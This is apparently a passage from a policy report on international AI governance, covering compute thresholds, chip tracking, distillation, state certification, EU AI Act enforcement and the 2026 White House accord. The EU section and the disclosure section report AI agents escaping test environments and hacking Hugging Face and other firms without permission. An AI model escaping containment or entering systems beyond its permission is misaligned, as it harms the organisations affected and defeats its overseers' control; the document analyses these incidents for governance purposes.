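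Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of an AI agreement into supervising known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones, and argue that the search for hidden chips will fail first. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the data centres for only 15 per cent of the total. One per cent of the 4.5 million chips without a known owner would be enough for the 10²⁶ run in the example. Inspectors with legal powers would find far more than researchers working from public records, though Koopmanschap and Barten do not account for political and legal obstacles.

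Compute requirements have already fallen below levels that many people thought safe to ignore. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic had accepted 10²⁶ as a starting point for regulation in California. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish explains in 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. He expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

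The European Union's AI Act already uses a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and some researchers have recommended raising it to 10²⁶ because the largest training runs keep growing. An AI body would have to choose between raising its threshold over time, to single out the few biggest developers, and lowering it, to catch every model with a given dangerous ability. Lowering it would oblige the body to supervise more and more people.

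Progress may also have accelerated since Ho and colleagues collected their data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the error OpenAI's models make when predicting computer code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. More compute and better algorithms both reduce this error, so the result doesn't give a new figure for efficiency.

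### Smuggled chips and copied models

Smuggling works because chips pass through many companies. Nvidia sells some directly and others through server makers, a few large distributors and many small resellers. Under American rules, Nvidia and the server makers aren't responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells a chip on, unless they knew the reseller meant to divert it. Foreign resellers are liable, but investigating them usually requires help from their governments. BIS also has a small budget and outdated technology. An AI body would have to do the same work in many more countries, presumably with less money.

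Models are harder to control than chips because they are so easy to copy. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, nobody can recall the copies. A body could act only before publication, and only against developers in countries that cooperate. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that running a model takes relatively few chips, so monitoring would give high confidence only if it covered nearly every cluster.

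Developers can also use distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Suppose one company spends 3 × 10²⁶ operations on a model, and another pays for millions of its answers and uses them to train a nearly equal model with 10²⁵. A threshold of 10²⁶ would cover only the first company. Ansari lists distillation among several ways around compute thresholds, along with enlarging a model after its initial training and using more compute when the model answers questions. The first company could block its competitor's accounts, but it would have to identify them among those of millions of ordinary customers. Control over access to closed models is therefore a weaker lever than it looks, because a competitor no longer needs access once it has copied enough of a model's abilities.

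### What compute still controls

Some readers took Anthropic's disclosure as evidence that controls on compute have already failed. backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring compute, in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covers most of the year's Claude models and that the strongest may have needed more compute. If such a model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, repeating it would still take 10²⁶ operations. His figures are guesses, but they are consistent with the disclosure.

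Kaplan still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies spend accordingly, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at about fourfold a year. Better algorithms help the company with the most chips as well as its competitors. If algorithms become six times as efficient in a year and a leading developer quadruples its compute, it can train with the equivalent of 24 times as much. A competitor with a fixed stock of chips gets only the sixfold gain, so it falls behind by a factor of four every year. This exaggerates the gap because developers don't put all their new compute into training, but a company cut off from new chips would still struggle to stay at the frontier.

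Many improvements may also work better at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that saves almost nothing in a small training run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. Ho and colleagues had to assume that progress is the same at every scale. If progress is slower in small runs, the table above overstates how quickly a small group could catch up.

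Control over chips is therefore more useful for slowing frontier companies than for preventing anyone from obtaining a known capability. Frontier companies need a steady supply of new chips and can't hide their largest data centres. But most of them are American or Chinese. The US government can already regulate the American ones, and an AI body could do so only with US consent. Chinese companies already can't legally buy many of the best chips, so threatening to withhold those chips would add little pressure, much as FATF's black list adds little pressure on Iran. A body could gain influence over Chinese companies by offering them chips in return for accepting inspections, as the IAEA offers help with civilian nuclear power, but the United States would have to agree to the sale.

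## Money, market access and reputation as levers for an AI body

An AI body with no control over chips could still pay states to accept its rules, close markets to those that refuse, or publish information about their conduct. Of these levers, only market access is already used for AI, by the European Union rather than an international organisation.

### Sharing models and compute

The best-known proposal for a monetary lever is the Frontier AI Collaborative, which a team led by Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind described in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). This partnership of governments and companies would buy access to advanced models, or pay for new ones, and supply them to countries that can't afford to develop their own. Precedents include Gavi, which negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies to vaccinate people in poor countries, and the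 IAEA's bank of nuclear fuel.

In this form the Collaborative is a development programme. It would become a lever if governments had to accept rules such as stricter regulation of AI companies or limits on military AI before they could join. Ho and colleagues describe this use as more speculative.

How much a government would concede depends on its alternative to membership. Suppose access through the Collaborative is worth 100 a year to a government, and a free open-weight model would be worth 80. Losing its membership would leave it only 20 worse off, so it would reject any rule that burdened it by more than 20.

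Compute is harder to replace. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, puts Africa's share of the world's most powerful supercomputers below 1 per cent. Relative to income, the processors used for AI often cost 10 to 30 times as much there as in developed countries. A government in that position might accept a fairly demanding rule in return for a share of a data centre.

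The Collaborative's offer of cheap compute would have the most influence over states that can't afford advanced chips, but those states are unlikely to train a dangerous model. The United States and China would be its suppliers, and their leading developers can raise far more money from investors than the Collaborative could offer them. The IMF similarly has little influence over members that don't need to borrow. The Collaborative would matter more if developers began moving to countries with loose rules. Cheap compute could persuade a government not to attract them with such rules, provided the compute was worth more than the investment the government turned away.

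An AI body that offered access to models in return for following its rules would have to compete with the United States. At a summit in India in February 2026, the US delegation rejected global governance of AI and promoted American AI exports to allies instead, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A government that can get American models directly from the United States has less reason to accept the body's rules.

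Ho and colleagues also warn that many countries lack the training and infrastructure to benefit from advanced AI even if they can get it, that the models could help people do harm, and that recipients might copy them. Governments would concede more to get a more capable model, but they could also do more damage with it. The Collaborative could limit this risk by running models on its own servers and selling access, which it could later cut off. It would lose this leverage if it handed over the models themselves.

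Other proposals would share money rather than technology. Under the windfall clause that Cullen O'Keefe and others developed in 2020, AI companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits. The World Internet Conference suggests AI development funds run through the United Nations and the World Bank, and debt relief for countries that meet targets for building up their technology. The debt relief resembles IMF conditionality, but the targets would require little of governments that they don't already want to do in most cases. To use debt relief as a lever for safety, lenders would have to tie it to rules on AI.

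### Certifying states and closing markets to the rest

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose a five-step plan for an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states rather than companies. They leave out military AI because they expect agreement on it to take longer.

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for the most advanced models.
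2. Each government passes laws and sets up a regulator to apply the standards to its own companies.
3. The IAIO checks the state's laws and regulator, and certifies the state if they meet the standards.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified states or whose makers relied on it. They can also stop exporting AI chips to those states.
5. After a transition period, states have to apply these bans to keep their own certificates.

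National regulators would deal with the companies, so a state with leading developers would not have to show their secrets to foreign inspectors. A state with no inspectors of its own could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf.

The fifth step addresses the burden that enforcement places on whoever carries it out. Suppose a ban would lose an importing country 5 in trade and gain it only 1 in safety, because most of the benefit goes to other countries. The country would not impose the ban voluntarily, but it would do so to avoid losing a certificate worth 50. Trager and colleagues point out that governments would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules, whereas normally they have to act together to enforce them.

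But the certificate is worth 50 only if the other members would cut off a state that stopped enforcing. They could easily cut off a small importer. If they cut off the United States, they would lose models and cloud services that many of their own businesses use, so each would have reason to wait for the others to act first. FATF has never put a G7 country on its grey list, and an AI body would have just as much trouble withdrawing an American certificate.

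The import ban would also be hard to apply to ordinary goods. Customs officers cannot tell by looking at a car whether its engineers used an uncertified model, so they would need records from every supplier. Governments could more easily block shipments of chips and online AI services, whose providers they can identify.

A ban that treats countries differently may also break trade rules, which Trager and colleagues discuss in an appendix. An exporting state could complain to the WTO, but the importing state could usually block an unfavourable ruling by appealing.

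Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to set milestones for the new body, and wanted governments to agree on its structure within six months. Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but no body followed. The Bletchley Declaration had 28 signatories and focused heavily on safety, according to MeriTalk, while the declaration from the 2026 summit in New Delhi stresses "industry-led voluntary measures". The plan requires governments to agree on minimum standards, and they do not. Trager and colleagues also suggest starting with a small group of states. Ho and colleagues warn that such a group can decide faster but may find it harder to recruit others later.

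### The European Union's use of its market

The European Union already controls access to a large market for AI. Its AI Act binds companies that supply general-purpose models there, wherever they are based. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

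Suppose a company has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion, including €8 billion from the EU. The largest possible fine is €1.2 billion, while exclusion from the EU market would cost it €8 billion a year in turnover. But exclusion would also hurt European businesses that had built products on the company's model. A fine harms few others, so the Commission is more likely to use it, and it may therefore be the stronger threat even though it is smaller.

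Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a Llama model that could process images, citing regulatory uncertainty. This did Meta little harm because it was giving the model away, but a company that sells subscriptions to millions of Europeans would lose more by withdrawing.

The first test of the Commission's powers concerns AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and three other firms (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The case had reached the Commission by mid-October (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). The Commission asked both companies how they test and contain their models, and it was still assessing their replies on 6 December. Formal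 investigations could begin that month.

In the first four months of its new powers, the Commission has asked questions but has not fined anyone or restricted a model over these incidents. It's too early to call this weak enforcement, because ICANN took more than two years to end a registrar's contract under its new rules on abuse.

A bigger worry is whether the Act applies to the incidents at all. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree, and that some argue the Act's research exemption covers tests of this kind. If they are right, the Commission can regulate the models a company sells in Europe but not what the company does with a model in its own laboratory. A lever based on market access leaves this gap unless the law makes permission to sell any model depend on how the company develops all its models.

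### Rating states

The World Internet Conference wants continuous assessments of how far each state takes part in AI governance. It would link the results to the state's international reputation to discourage governments from leaving agreements. The WTO's Trade Policy Review is one precedent for this proposal.

The figures it cites show how such a rating could mislead. Only seven of the 193 UN members took part in all seven major AI governance initiatives of recent years, and 118 took part in none, but some of these initiatives came from clubs such as the G7 that most states can't join. In a separate index of 40 countries, six had signed all five main declarations on AI safety. A government can sign every declaration without changing what its companies do, so a rating based on signatures wouldn't measure compliance or effectiveness.

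A better rating would assess whether a state has a regulator with the staff and legal powers to inspect AI developers. Its users would still need a reason to act on it, as banks act on FATF's list because they fear fines. Cloud companies face no such fines for building data centres in countries with weak AI laws. Officials who license chip exports could use the rating, but only if their governments told them to.

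### What companies disclose

The public knows about the escaped agents largely because developers reported them. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These disclosures led the Commission to begin its inquiry, and led American officials and companies to include a promise about such incidents in an agreement.

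These consequences could also discourage honesty. Suppose reporting an incident leads to investigations and bad publicity that cost a company 30. If it stays silent, there is a 10 per cent chance that someone finds out, which would cost it 100. The expected cost of silence is only 10, so the company says nothing. At those odds, disclosure is the better choice only if being caught hiding an incident costs more than 300. An AI body that relied on companies' reports would therefore need heavy penalties for concealment, or mild treatment for companies that come forward. It would also need its own way of finding incidents, or the companies with the worst records might look the safest.

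### The White House accord

The most prominent voluntary promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. At each company, an internal team is to check these controls, and an outside auditor is to assess whether they work. A committee of independent directors is to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

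The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026) and said that AI companies should police themselves. It had no penalties or timetable (Stan, *'This is a start'*, 2026). On 3 December the White House announced dates (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

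| Deadline | Promise | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety | Little, unless the company describes the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company names one |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | The plan itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place | Any standards the company publishes |
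| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | Whether the company reports one |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The board meeting is not a firm commitment either, since the companies only "will aim to" hold it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

If all six companies meet these deadlines, that will be weak evidence that the accord changed their conduct. Stan reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted it, and companies seldom write rules they expect to break. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had already published their own risk management frameworks. The demand for an outside auditor probably requires a bigger change from what the companies would have done anyway. Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the White House lunch at which the others agreed to the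 accord, but neither company signed it, and neither has suffered any obvious harm from staying out.

The accord may still have some force. Its text allows the promises to be made law later, so a company that ignores them risks stricter rules. American law also forbids companies to deceive consumers, so a company that falsely claimed to have been audited could be liable. The government's follow-up within about two months suggests that officials want some results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, is less impressed and summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

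The government's own review of new models is also not public. Under an executive order of June 2026, federal officials can examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the confidential framework for these reviews. Secrecy may protect trade secrets and details that would help attackers, but customers can't choose a model because it did well in a review if they never learn the result.

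### Promises kept and broken

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Several large developers did so, which suggests the promise had some effect, though some of them had already published frameworks before Seoul.

Other promises were delayed or disputed. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft framework in time for the Paris summit and said it would finish it by May, but didn't release the final version until August. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and took weeks to publish safety information about it. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments, while Google said it was honouring them. They could disagree partly because the commitments set no deadline for publishing test results.

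There is no good evidence that either company lost customers over these delays. Buyers mostly compare models on quality and price, and they can't easily judge a safety framework. Insurers have more reason to study the risk, and in 2025 some American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from business policies. But such an exclusion treats careful and careless developers alike, so it gives developers no reason to improve. Investors might react to a fine or a lawsuit, but they would be reacting more to the legal penalty than to the broken promise.

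An audit result could change this if someone with money at stake relied on it. Insurers could charge less to cover products built on models that had passed an audit, or governments could buy only from developers whose models had passed. Both would need published results and a common standard, and the accord doesn't guarantee either.

### International bodies in late 2026

No worldwide organisation set up for AI can penalise a state or a company. For comparison, the table includes the European Commission and the American testing centre, neither of which is worldwide.

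| Body or proposal | What it does | Lever |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI | Assess evidence and bring governments together | Weak reputational lever at most |
| UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union | Publish ethical guidance and technical standards | None of their own |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Sets binding duties and requires states to report | Reputational |
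| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Runs joint tests and develops methods | None of its own |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests models that companies agree to share | None if a company refuses |
| China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization | Would promote cooperation on AI | Possibly access to technology |
| Britain's proposed Manchester Compact | Would cover oversight, disclosure and independent checks | Reputational, if states adopt it |
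| European Commission | Enforces the AI Act | Market access and fines |

The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create the panel and the dialogue. The panel has 40 experts, and its reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. It can give governments a common account of the risks, but it doesn't judge whether a government has broken a rule. The review *International AI Institutions* gives a reason not to expect too much of the panel early on. The UN's climate panel, the usual precedent, followed almost two decades of international scientific assessments, and researchers agree less about the risks of AI than about those of climate change.

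The network of national institutes, founded in 2024, has more technical skill. Its members have tested AI agents together, which could lead to a common standard that outsiders understand. But the institutes often depend on developers for access to models. Giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes how the American centre evaluates early versions of models that three companies agreed to share. An institute that publicly criticised a company's model might lose access to the next one.

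Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November 2026 and plans to promote it when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office says the compact would commit countries to human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, unlike most international AI groups. But it works by consensus, so either country could weaken the text, and it has no staff to check what members do afterwards. If countries agreed to publish incidents in a standard form, the compact would make breaches easier to detect, but penalties would not become much more likely unless regulators, insurers or buyers used the information.

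### One body, several bodies or national law

*International AI Institutions* counts 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorts them by seven functions, from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions. It also sets out alternatives, such as adapting existing organisations or relying on national laws that have effects abroad.

One strong body could combine powers that separate bodies can't. It could offer models and compute to states that accept inspection, apply the same standard everywhere, and withdraw the benefits if a state broke the rules. Developers would face one set of rules instead of dozens, and couldn't avoid them by moving. The IAEA similarly combines inspections with technical help. But such a body would need both the United States and China to take part, because they control most of what it would have to share or withhold. Either could insist on a veto, as the United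 States has at the IMF, and a single body with a veto can fail all at once, as the WTO's appeals system did. Its standards might also be out of date by the time governments agreed on them.

Several linked bodies could start sooner than a single one, because each would need the consent of fewer states. The UN panel could assess the science, national institutes could test models, and the governments of large markets could decide who may sell there. If one of them stalled, the others could continue. But a finding by one body has no effect unless another acts on it, as national regulators do with FATF's list. Developers could also exploit differences between the bodies' rules.

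National law has the levers that already work. The Commission can fine companies and the United States can refuse export licences for chips without waiting for an international agreement. One jurisdiction's rules can also spread if a company finds it easier to follow them everywhere. But Trager and colleagues argue that country-by-country regulation will be inadequate in some places and inconsistent in others. Governments may also regulate their own developers lightly for fear of falling behind foreign ones, the kind of problem international agreements are supposed to solve. And national law has limited reach. The Commission can't fine a Chinese company that sells only in China, and American export licences don't cover what American companies do in their laboratories at home.

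As of late 2026, there is little prospect of one strong body, so the practical choice is between national laws that operate separately and national laws that respond to shared findings. The second option would require a government with a large market to commit in advance to act when an international body found a serious breach, including by one of its own companies, and no government has done so.
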